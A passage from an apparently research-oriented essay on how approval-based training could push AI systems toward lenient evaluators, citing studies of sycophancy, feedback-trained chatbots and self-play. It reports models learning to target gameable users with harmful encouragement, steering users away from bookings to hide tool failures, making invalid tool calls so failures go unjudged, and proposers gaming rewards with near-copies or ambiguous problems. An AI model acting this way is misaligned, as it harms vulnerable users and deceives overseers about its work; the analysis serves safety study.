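An invented example shows how such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users approve 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of sound advice, while other users approve 10% of encouraging replies and 80% of sound advice. If the model gives everyone sound advice, 79% of its replies win approval. If it encourages everyone, only about 12% do. If it encourages only the gameable users and gives the others sound advice, just over 80% do. Overall approval is only about one percentage point higher than when everyone gets sound advice, but approval from the gameable users triples, so training strongly favours encouragement in conversations with them.

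The assistant in the earlier example couldn't tell its ten raters apart, so the seven credulous ones shaped how it treated the three careful ones. Here the model can tell users apart, so having 98 careful users doesn't protect the other two.

With these numbers, encouragement raises the model's expected reward only if the user is at least 54% likely to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, reaching that probability requires a clue about 57 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The background notes contained such a clue, because only the gameable users' notes hinted at gullibility.

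The researchers ran further tests to check whether the model could learn whom to exploit without practically being told. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility. The researchers suspect that mentioning gullibility made the model more careful at first. In another test, the two groups started with identical information, so the model could distinguish them only by how they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

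The model therefore needed only a cue that predicted the ratings, not an understanding of gullibility. An AGI with human reviewers could use a reviewer's job title or typing speed in the same way. Even if overseers removed every mention of how strict each reviewer was, they might leave plenty of other clues.

The study's other limits are harder to address. Language models gave all the feedback, and the researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. For instance, the booking tool always failed. They wanted to show that targeting can emerge, and we can't infer from their results how often it does with real people.

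The model also had no control over which users it met. In the longer conversations, simulated users could leave early, but that didn't affect who came next. The study therefore shows a model adapting its behaviour to the lenient evaluators it was given, but it couldn't test whether the model would seek them out.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so developers who relied on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

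The tests missed most of the problem. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Reading a sample of real conversations would be better, but the sample would have to be large. If 2% of users were gameable, and every conversation with them went badly but no others did, someone who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

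The other safeguard used a language model to judge conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, even if users had liked them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The versions often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking task, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This also avoided admitting the error and was harder for the judge to recognise. In the therapy and politics tasks, the judge removed the worst conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful replies by training on the borderline conversations that remained.

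A filter like this adds a second evaluator with different weaknesses, and training then favours whatever both approve. It works best if the judge's blind spots don't overlap with the users'. The booking judge was told in its instructions that users couldn't see the tool's errors, but it still let the subtle steering through.

The researchers also took a model trained on therapy users, 10% of whom were gameable, and had it write out its reasoning before it replied. When asked directly, it answered that recommending drug use was never excusable. In its written reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Asking an AGI about its standards might similarly reveal nothing about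 how it treats its most lenient reviewers.

### Sycophancy that depends on the user

Later studies tested models from several companies, none of them trained for the experiment, and their results on targeting are less alarming. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how often models agree with users who are wrong. When users simply stated a mistaken opinion, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether users described themselves as beginners or as advanced made almost no difference, changing the rate by at most 4.4% for any model.

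If the models had learned that beginners are easier to fool, they should have agreed with beginners more than with experts. But expertise is a poor predictor of leniency, because an expert who has just stated an opinion may enjoy agreement as much as a beginner does. A user's past reactions to criticism would be a better predictor, and memory features can give a model this information.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested how memory of a user affects sycophancy. When models had a stored profile of the user, sycophantic agreement rose 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier conversations with the user had a smaller effect on these models, with increases of 2%, 4% and 12% respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, agreement rose 25% with earlier conversations and didn't change significantly with profiles. GPT 5.1 didn't change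 significantly with either.

Much of these increases may come from having any context at all, or from instructions to personalise the reply, rather than from models learning who likes agreement. Users' demographics made no significant difference, and neither did how well a model understood the user. For some models, made-up conversations raised agreement about as much as real ones. If context or instructions are the cause, the models would become more sycophantic toward everyone they remember, including strict users who would rather they weren't.

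Memory can make a model's standards more lenient or stricter. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined models that write notes for themselves after harmless sessions and read them in later ones. The models graded 1,000 mathematical proofs, 462 strong and 538 flawed. Notes about empathy led two Claude Opus models to give higher grades to flawed proofs, while notes about rigour led all five models tested to give lower grades to strong ones. Nearly all the notes included a rule for future sessions, and the notes about rigour were more likely to include one about how to judge the user's work. A strict user might therefore make a model too strict, whereas Williams and colleagues' training would only push it toward whatever that user rewarded.

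### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have also trained models on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for training another. The rest of the reward came from helpfulness and safety scores based on trained annotators' judgments.

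They compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the version that gave them none. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28% but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%, compared with 4% for the smaller weight. Safety scores fell too. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

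The chatbot also began saying goodbye too much. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily used "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

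This resembles Armstrong's agent, which waits until someone is tired to ask its question. People are more generous at the end of a chat, so a model can benefit from reaching the end sooner even if it can't choose whom it talks to. However, the reward came from predicted hearts, so the model may only have learned which words the predictor scored highly.

Users gave these hearts to about one message in a thousand. The predictor could not distinguish satisfied users who never pressed the button from unhappy ones. A feedback button selects the evaluators before anyone trains a model to please them, and it probably favours people who enjoy expressing affection to a chatbot.

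*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, recommends against rewarding models directly with such signals. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers considered using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and often rewarded the final answer but not an early clarifying question. The balance of positive and negative feedback also varied with the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a model that predicts thumbs-up can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.

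Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators. Because of these biases and the failure of one version of the model, they decided to use the predicted reactions only to help select training examples. The failed version's replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. Engagement with live users barely changed on one measure and fell by 2.9% on another. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning sign. Comparing separate groups of evaluators in this way could also reveal an AGI that was fitting its work to one group.

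### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives several likely causes of a model update's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

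The decision to release the update shows how an organisation, rather than the model itself, can move toward lenient evaluators. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although none identified sycophancy as the problem. In an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

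The episode is good evidence that feedback from real users can make a widely used model more sycophantic, at least in combination with other changes. OpenAI doesn't report that the model treated easily pleased users differently, so it can't confirm the targeting that Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

### Avoiding a verdict and choosing a judge

A model can sometimes influence whether anyone judges it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' responses. Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours.

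Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The training system originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. It also learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures, and it changed the reward when monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits.

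Suppose half of such a model's tasks are easy, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If every task counts, its success rate is 55%. If it avoids being judged on all the hard tasks, its recorded success rate rises to 90%, although it has become less useful. An approval-driven AGI could likewise improve its record by keeping its weakest work away from strict reviewers, or from any reviewer.

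Composer still didn't choose between judges. Eight searches of preprints on this and closely related questions found no experiment in which a language model picks its own reviewer, grader or approver. One may exist elsewhere, for example in a company's unpublished work.

In the closest experiment, *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to choose one of six AI agents as its partner on a task. They described the candidates as equally capable and different only in personality. In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the anxious one 14 times. It never chose the agreeable one, even in 225 further trials in which the model had a personality of its own. In those further trials, it also chose candidates with its own personality less often than chance.

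The anxious candidate did best on analytical tasks, where the model chose it 36.7% of the time, nearly always because it would look for flaws and double-check assumptions. This is some evidence against a general preference for pleasant partners. But the model was choosing a partner to help with the work rather than a reviewer to decide whether it passed, and it had nothing to gain from a partner's approval. The results might be very different after training in which agreeable reviewers gave more reward.

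An agent's goal should strongly affect which evaluators it favours. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a system that chooses which teacher to learn from. It is designed to find the correct reward as quickly as possible, so it picks the teacher whose answer should be most informative and has no incentive to favour one who flatters it.

Researchers could test whether a language model drifts toward lenient evaluators by adding one step to Williams and colleagues' experiment. After each conversation, the model would select its next user from either the gameable or the non-gameable group. If training on approval made it select the gameable group more often, while a model trained with a separate average for each group did not, that would be direct evidence of the drift. The calculation in the previous section predicts this result for simple learners, but we don't know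 how strong the effect would be in a language model with safety training.

### When critical users leave

Even if a model doesn't select its evaluators, they can become more lenient as a group if strict users leave faster than lenient ones. People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, and those who remain provide the next round of feedback.

Suppose that a product starts with 500 lenient users, who approve 90% of its answers, and 500 strict ones, who approve 50%. Each month, 95% of the lenient users stay and 80% of the strict ones do. Average approval is 70% at first. After ten months, about 299 lenient users and 54 strict ones remain, and average approval is 84%, although the answers haven't changed. For any mix of users, the change over one month is

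change in average approval = Cov(approval, chance of staying) / average chance of staying

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who approve more are also likelier to stay. In the first month, this gives 0.015 / 0.875, or a rise of about 1.7 percentage points.

New users slow the process but don't necessarily stop it. If 25 lenient and 25 strict users join each month, the product eventually has 500 lenient users and 125 strict ones, and average approval settles at 82%.

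Han and colleagues report some evidence that departures depend on approval. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. Users whose thumbs-down ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in hearts with 8% higher odds. These effects are modest. If a typical user had a 50% chance of staying, one whose thumbs-down ratio was 40 points higher would have about a 43% chance.

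The figures are correlations, so they can't show whether the users who left were strict or had questions the chatbot handled badly. In the second case, those who remain could be just as strict but have easier questions. Neither of the Meta studies measured whether its users became more lenient over time, so that change is only inferred from how people leave.

Training could speed up the drift. In the earlier example of a hard question, credulous users approve of a confident guess and careful users approve of an admission of ignorance. If a product starts with 40 credulous and 60 careful users, admitting ignorance gets more approval, so training favours honesty. But if credulous users stay at the same monthly rate as the lenient users above, and careful users at the same rate as the strict ones, about 34 credulous and 31 careful users remain after three months. Training then favours guessing,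 which gives the careful users another reason to leave.

A model that could recognise careful users might keep these critics using the product by being honest with them and guessing for everyone else. Their approval would be misleading, however, because they would never see how the model treated other users.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep learning from the users who remain. Nie and colleagues found that training on conversations from the latest version of their model, rather than on older conversations, improved one measure of engagement by 10.6%. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But only people who stay can report long-term satisfaction, so the measure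 could miss those who left because of the flattery.

Users of some products are hard to satisfy with pleasant answers. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to satisfy people doing real work than to pass a simulated test, and Cursor can check whether a user keeps the code that Composer writes. A programmer will notice when the software crashes, however friendly the assistant was. Softening is more likely in companionship or general advice, where a user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

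Developers can reduce the effect by keeping some evaluators who take part whether or not they like the product. Paid annotators are an example, provided the company doesn't replace the ones who complain. Developers could also survey people who leave, or give the remaining strict users more weight to make up for those who left. To check whether the pool has become more lenient, they could have current users rate the same set of old answers every few months.

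## Attainability: standards within reach, in people and in training

People often measure themselves against someone much better than they are. This can help them, and it seems to help most when they think they could eventually do as well. Attainability differs from leniency, because a standard can be within reach and still take years of work to meet. An approval-driven AGI might also favour reachable standards, either because its designers copied the human feelings behind this preference or because of the way machines learn.

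### Stars who inspire and stars who don't

In 1997, the psychologists Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda published experiments on how people react to "superstars". In one, accounting students read about an outstanding fourth-year accounting student. Reading about the star raised first-years' ratings of themselves, but not fourth-years'. The first-years still had time to match the star, while the fourth-years had nearly finished their degrees. In another experiment, students who believed their abilities could improve were more inspired by the star than students who believed their abilities were fixed.

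Lockwood and Kunda argued that a star can also deflate people who see no chance of similar success, but they had better evidence that stars inspire than that they deflate. The star also had to seem relevant. In the 1997 work, people responded to a role model in their own field but not to one in a different career. Lockwood's dissertation, *How Do People Respond to Role Models?*, found that the careers don't have to match if people can draw an analogy between themselves and the role model.

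These experiments measured how people saw themselves, not whose approval they wanted. It seems likely that an inspired first-year would value a compliment from the star, and that a discouraged student might decide that such people's opinions don't matter. But this is an inference, and why role models motivate people is also unsettled. Morgenroth, Ryan and Peters complain in *The Motivational Theory of Role Modeling* that research on role models has tended to ignore research on motivation.

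An AGI with human-like reactions would rarely be in the fourth-years' position, because it would have no deadline like graduation and plenty of evidence that its abilities can improve. It might therefore find demanding human experts inspiring for longer than most people would.

### Admiring a group that won't let you in

Some standards are out of reach because other people exclude those who aspire to them. Merton, who helped bring reference groups into sociology, sorted the people outside a group by whether they want to join it and whether they are eligible. Someone who wants to join is a candidate for membership if they are eligible, and what Merton called a "marginal man" if they can never join.

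*Theory of Reference Group*, a textbook unit on Merton's ideas, gives the example of a village boy who starts copying the manners of pupils at the Doon School, an elite Indian boarding school. Merton called this "anticipatory socialisation", which means taking on the values of a group before joining it. If the boy wins a place, his practice will help him fit in. If the school would never admit him, he gains nothing there, and his friends at home may dislike him for putting on airs.

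Merton thought that people in a rigid society are less likely to take an outside group as their reference group, especially if they consider the ranks morally right. Even when their lives are harder, they may therefore feel less deprived than people in an open society, who keep comparing themselves with those who are better off. Attainability can thus give people a reason to care about standards they currently fail to meet, instead of leading them to comfortable ones.

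An AGI could win human approval without becoming human, much as a foreign chef can win over local diners. Eligibility would matter only if the AGI wanted to belong, or if people refused to approve of anything a machine did. In the second case, better work would not win approval, and the AGI would be in a similar position to the village boy.

### Choosing the Joneses

In *Choosing the Joneses*, the economists Falk and Knell (2004) turned this trade-off into a formula. Earlier economic models usually assumed that people compare themselves with a group they didn't choose, but Falk and Knell let people choose whom to compare themselves with. In their model, a low standard makes people feel better about their results (self-enhancement), while a high one motivates them (self-improvement), which the model represents by making the same effort feel less tiring.

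A person in the model gets satisfaction, u, of

u = α ln(c − θ(1 − q)x − θqg) + β(1 − δ) ln(1 − e) + θqβδ ln(g)

Here c is the person's achievement, equal to their ability a times their effort e. They choose the standard g, others impose the standard x, and q is the share of the overall standard that the person controls. The parameter θ is how much they care about comparisons, and δ is how strongly high standards motivate them. The weights α and β apply to achievement and the cost of effort, respectively.

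The chosen standard g appears twice. In the first term, raising it makes the person's achievement look worse. In the last term, raising it makes their effort easier to bear. The best compromise is

g = βδ(a − θ(1 − q)x) / μ, where μ = α + β(1 − δ) + βδθq

The standard people choose rises with their ability. For example, suppose that they choose their whole standard (q = 1), with θ = 0.5, α = 1, β = 4 and δ = 0.75. Someone with an ability of 70 then chooses a standard of 60 and achieves 50, while someone with an ability of 35 chooses 30 and achieves 25. The abler person could choose a standard of 30 and feel superior to it, but would then find the work harder to face. The less able person would find a standard of 60 too demoralising.

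With these numbers, both people aim 20% above what they will achieve, but if θ were 1, so that only the comparison mattered, anyone whose standard was entirely self-chosen would set it below their own achievement. Caring more about comparisons also makes people work harder. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the abler person's standard drops from 60 to about 48, while their achievement rises from 50 to about 54. The formula also implies that when others impose a higher standard, people partly compensate by choosing a lower one for themselves.

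Falk and Knell tested the link between ability and standards by asking 255 students in Zurich what grade they aspired to in their final university examination. Students with better school grades aspired to better final grades, even after controls for sex, age, subject and other factors. About 80% of the students also agreed that high goals made them try harder. Falk and Knell asked explicitly about aspirations rather than expectations, but students may not have kept the two apart, and people with good grades usually expect more good grades. The survey was also about goals, so it can't show that able people seek out stricter judges.

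In the formula, people choose demanding standards only because those standards make effort feel lighter. If δ is zero, the chosen standard is zero too. An AGI that wanted to compare well with others but didn't find effort tiring, or didn't find high goals motivating, would not have this reason to set itself a demanding standard. If it still ended up learning from demanding judges, something else would have to explain it.

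### Mixed verdicts

One possible reason is that judges who always give the same verdict can't teach much. Developers often train language models by having them attempt a task several times and comparing the results. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If an evaluator approves all the attempts or rejects them all, each one has the same reward as the average, and GRPO sets every weight to zero. A very strict or very lenient evaluator can therefore leave the learner with nothing to learn from.

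Suppose that an approval is worth 1, a rejection 0, and the evaluator approves each attempt independently with probability p. The variance of the reward, which measures how much the verdicts vary, is p(1 − p). With eight attempts, the probability that the evaluator approves some and rejects others is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Share of attempts approved | Variance of verdicts | Chance of a mixed verdict in eight attempts |
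|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 15% |

The 30% and 80% rows match the strict and lenient reviewers in the earlier example of the report-writing agent. A reward maximiser that can choose its reviewer would choose the lenient one, but if someone else assigns the reviewers, the agent learns somewhat more from the strict one. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to select training problems. It treats pass rates between 20% and 80% as useful because at least 83.2% of groups in that range contain both passes and failures.

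How sharply learning peaks at intermediate approval rates depends on the training method. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains that the signal follows p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts approved, if the rewards are unmodified, but follows the square root of that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Both versions peak at 50% approval, but an evaluator who approves 2% of attempts provides about 28% of the maximum signal with the division and 8% without it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) similarly proves an upper limit on the size of each update that is highest when half of the attempts pass.

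Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare verdicts large weights. If an evaluator approves one attempt in eight, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and each rejected attempt gets −0.4. With four approvals and four rejections, the weights are 1 and −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the rare success may be luck, in which case training strongly reinforces an attempt that deserved no credit. When an evaluator approves nearly everything, the rare rejections get the large weights instead. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that as a model improves, the weight on its successes falls to almost nothing while the weight on its few remaining failures keeps growing.

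Varied verdicts from a moderately strict evaluator are useful for training only if the evaluator approves the better attempts. The confused reviewer in an earlier example approved 70% of everything, good or bad, and would give a mixed verdict 94% of the time. Because those verdicts don't depend on the quality of the work, the updates they cause cancel out on average and only add noise.

Some evidence suggests that unattainable tasks hold models back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that performance was lower when models failed every attempt at a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). But weaker models fail more problems in any case, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from the missing training signal.

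A strict evaluator can avoid this problem by giving partial credit. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with checkpoints, which show how far each attempt got even when all of them fail. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its agents scored 18.67 percentage points higher than those from the best competing method that also generated its own training tasks. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects every report but says which sections were sound can teach an agent that isn't yet good enough to pass.

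### How the best teacher changes

The share of work an evaluator approves depends on the agent's ability as well as on the evaluator. For example, an agent's early reports might satisfy a lenient reviewer half the time and a strict one 2% of the time. The lenient reviewer then gives mixed verdicts on 99% of groups of eight reports and the strict one on 15%, so the agent learns mostly from the lenient one. Later, the lenient reviewer approves 98% of the agent's reports and the strict one 50%. The strict reviewer now gives mixed verdicts on 99% of groups and the lenient one on 15%, so the agent learns mostly from the strict one.

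This is evaluator drift toward stricter judges. It resembles Falk and Knell's result, in which standards rise with ability, and fits the finding that experts ask for more criticism than beginners. But the agent doesn't need to be ambitious or find high standards motivating. The drift requires only that training compares the agent's attempts and that reviewers keep seeing its work.

The drift can easily reverse if the agent chooses its reviewers. Suppose it sends four of its eight attempts at a report to the strict reviewer and four to the lenient one. GRPO compares all eight with the same average, so the agent learns to send its work to the lenient reviewer, as with the single baseline described earlier. If one reviewer judges all eight attempts, the choice of reviewer can't explain why one attempt did better than another, so training favours neither reviewer.

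Designers could therefore get quite different results from the same reviewers and algorithm. They should give each group of attempts to a single reviewer, and make that assignment themselves.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can control how often it succeeds by choosing its own tasks, much as it can by choosing its reviewers. Whether it picks trivial tasks depends largely on what it gets rewarded for.

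In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. In each round, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. They then learned whether they had succeeded. Nobody rewarded them for learning more recipes or warned them that a test on all the potions would follow.

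People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose them even more often, and most of the models were also more likely than people to choose the same potion again. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had kept using recipes they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose easy potions about as often as people did and, when tested on the six potions from the game, got nearly all of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, so its preference for easy potions can't simply have been a way to collect successes.

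The models may have interpreted the game reasonably. A player who wants to brew potions successfully should repeat a recipe that works, and only a player who wants to learn has a reason to try the others. Most of the people seem to have wanted to learn even though they weren't rewarded for it. The researchers didn't train the models on the game, so the models' choices reflect tendencies from earlier training rather than a response to the game's rewards. These models date from 2025, and the difference between Gemini and the rest suggests that such tendencies can vary a lot between models.

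Other researchers train models to set tasks. In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them, and a single model can play both roles. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes an early version from robotics in which the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed. That reward discourages trivial problems but encourages impossible ones.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) gives the proposer no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that fail. The proposer therefore does best with fairly hard problems, although the paper describes the reward as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability p of success, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

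Even suitably hard problems can do little to help a solver improve. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer to write mathematical theorems for a solver to prove, with software checking the proofs. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, its theorems became long and convoluted, and over 80% eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or". The solver could prove some of these theorems, but they did little to help it prove the researchers' target theorems.

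Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third role, the guide, which scored each theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem. The guide started from the same model as the other two but didn't change during self-play, so the proposer couldn't gradually lower the guide's standards. With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four tries per problem.

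### When a model agrees with itself

A much worse collapse can occur when the solver's reward doesn't depend on the right answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model to write short programs and predict what they would print. In some runs, the solver earned a reward when its 16 answers to a problem agreed with one another, correct or not. The researchers also trained with and without a filter that accepted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice.

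With the filter, the model's accuracy on test problems rose from about 14% to 67%, even when agreement was its only reward. Without the filter, the model had in effect found a standard it could always meet, since its answers agreed almost perfectly even as accuracy fell below 1%. Agreement was easiest on ambiguous problems, so bad problems earned higher rewards than good ones.

Rewarding correct answers instead of agreement didn't prevent the collapse. The proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, and the solver learned nothing from them. In a simpler programming language, where every program had only one possible output, models rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed, but those rewarded for agreement still did.

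Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which problems enter training matters more than refining the reward. For an approval-driven AGI, the equivalent would be controlling which work gets reviewed. Strict, accurate reviewers won't help much if the AGI sends them only work on which no verdict could be wrong, such as advice so vague that it fits any outcome.

### Rewarding progress

Designers can also reward an agent for learning progress, the change in how often it succeeds at a task, rather than for success itself. Such an agent stops pursuing tasks it has mastered, because its success rate can't rise further, and hopeless tasks, because its success rate stays at zero.

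The same rule could guide an agent's choice of evaluators. If a lenient reviewer approved 95% of the agent's work both last month and this month, progress is zero. If a strict reviewer went from approving 10% to 25%, progress is 15 percentage points, so the agent should go back to the strict one. The confused reviewer approves 70% whatever the agent does, so progress is also zero and the agent would stop choosing that reviewer. But a rule that looked only for mixed verdicts would have rated the confused reviewer highly.

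*MAGELLAN* (2025) trained a language model to predict its own learning progress and choose goals accordingly. The agent mastered every goal in a simulated world called Little-Zoo, while earlier methods failed unless experts gave them extensive information about the goals. Agents that seek novelty instead of learning progress can get stuck chasing things that are always new but they can't control.

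*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates progress more directly. It calculates how training on a proposed problem would change the solver, and how training on a set of target problems would. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the larger the proposer's reward. Compared with the reward from *Absolute Zero*, this improved average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on programming tests and by 2.7 points on mathematics problems, which the model hadn't practised.

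The method also gave the proposer a new shortcut. In tests on theorem proving, the proposer could see the theorem its reward was based on, and a copy of that theorem would change the solver in almost exactly the right direction. At one point, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers suppressed the copying by also rewarding differences from the original. An AGI rewarded for progress with its reviewers might find a different shortcut, such as sending each new reviewer bad work first to leave room for improvement.

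These systems seek progress because their designers programmed them to. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that most agents that direct their own learning still depend on a signal their designers supplied, such as novelty or learning progress. That signal is much harder to supply for tasks without a reliable check, which include much of what people would want an AGI's help with, such as advice on a career or a marriage. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without such a check, proposers favour familiar kinds of task, and difficulty may swing between trivial and impossible because nobody can measure how often the solver succeeds.

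### Discouragement without feelings

A discouraged student feels worse and may give up accounting. An AI in training whose eight attempts all fail gets no update from them, so it doesn't improve, but it will keep submitting work even if its overseers keep assigning the same strict reviewer. It would avoid that reviewer only if it could choose another and its reward favoured doing so. An AGI with Approval Reward might behave more like the student, because constant disapproval would be unpleasant and give it a motive to stop caring about whoever disapproves. Designers could leave out that reaction, but they could not avoid losing information when every verdict is the same.

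Exclusion depends on other people even more than discouragement does. The village boy suffers because a school rejects him and his friends resent him, and no learning algorithm produces that rejection or resentment. People could still create such barriers for an AGI by refusing to approve of its work, whatever its quality. It would then learn nothing from their verdicts about how to do better, and if it also had AI evaluators that gave mixed verdicts, those mixed verdicts would shape its behaviour instead.

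A very capable AGI could also end up learning little from human evaluators because they approved almost everything it did. If they approved 98% of its work, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain any disagreement. In those groups, a lone rejection would carry great weight, and some of those rejections would be mistakes. Evaluators who could still tell its good work from its best would have more influence on it, and they might well be other AI systems.

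Overseers could delay this by asking people which of two pieces of work is better instead of whether each is acceptable. Someone who would approve both still has to pick one, and that choice is useful for training as long as people can tell which is better.

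## Similarity: whether an AGI would count humans or other AIs as its peers

People often compare themselves with others who resemble them, partly because such comparisons are more precise. The same reason could lead an AGI to compare itself with other AI systems. People's other reasons come from growing up, working and competing alongside particular people, and an AGI would have those reasons only if its training or design supplied something similar.

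### Precise comparisons

Leon Festinger argued in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they compare themselves with other people when they have no objective test. The more someone's ability differs from their own, the less they compare themselves with that person. A beginner at chess, for example, doesn't judge their progress by playing grandmasters.

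Chess ratings can show how much precision is at stake. Under the Elo system, and ignoring draws, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

How much we can learn about a player's strength from one game is proportional to p(1 − p), the same expression that measured how much a reviewer's verdicts vary.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's chance of winning | Information from one game, relative to an even match |
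|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 76% | 73% |
| 400 | 91% | 33% |
| 800 | 99% | 4% |

A chess player learns roughly as much about their own strength from one game against an equal as from 25 games against someone rated 800 points higher or lower. The best chess programs are so far ahead of humans that their developers measure progress by having programs play one another. An AGI that was far better than people at some task, and wanted to know exactly how good it was, would have the same reason to compare itself with other AIs.

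Festinger's theory left some doubt about which kind of similarity matters. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes*, a later psychologist, Arrowood, called it a "masterpiece of ambiguity". If people look for others with the same ability, they must already know roughly how their abilities compare, so they can't learn much from the comparison. In 1977, George Goethals and John Darley proposed that people instead look for others who are similar in attributes that affect performance, such as age and training. A 60-year-old runner who loses to a 25-year-old may have lost because they are slow for their age or only because they are older. The runner would learn more about their own ability by losing to another 60-year-old who trains just as often.

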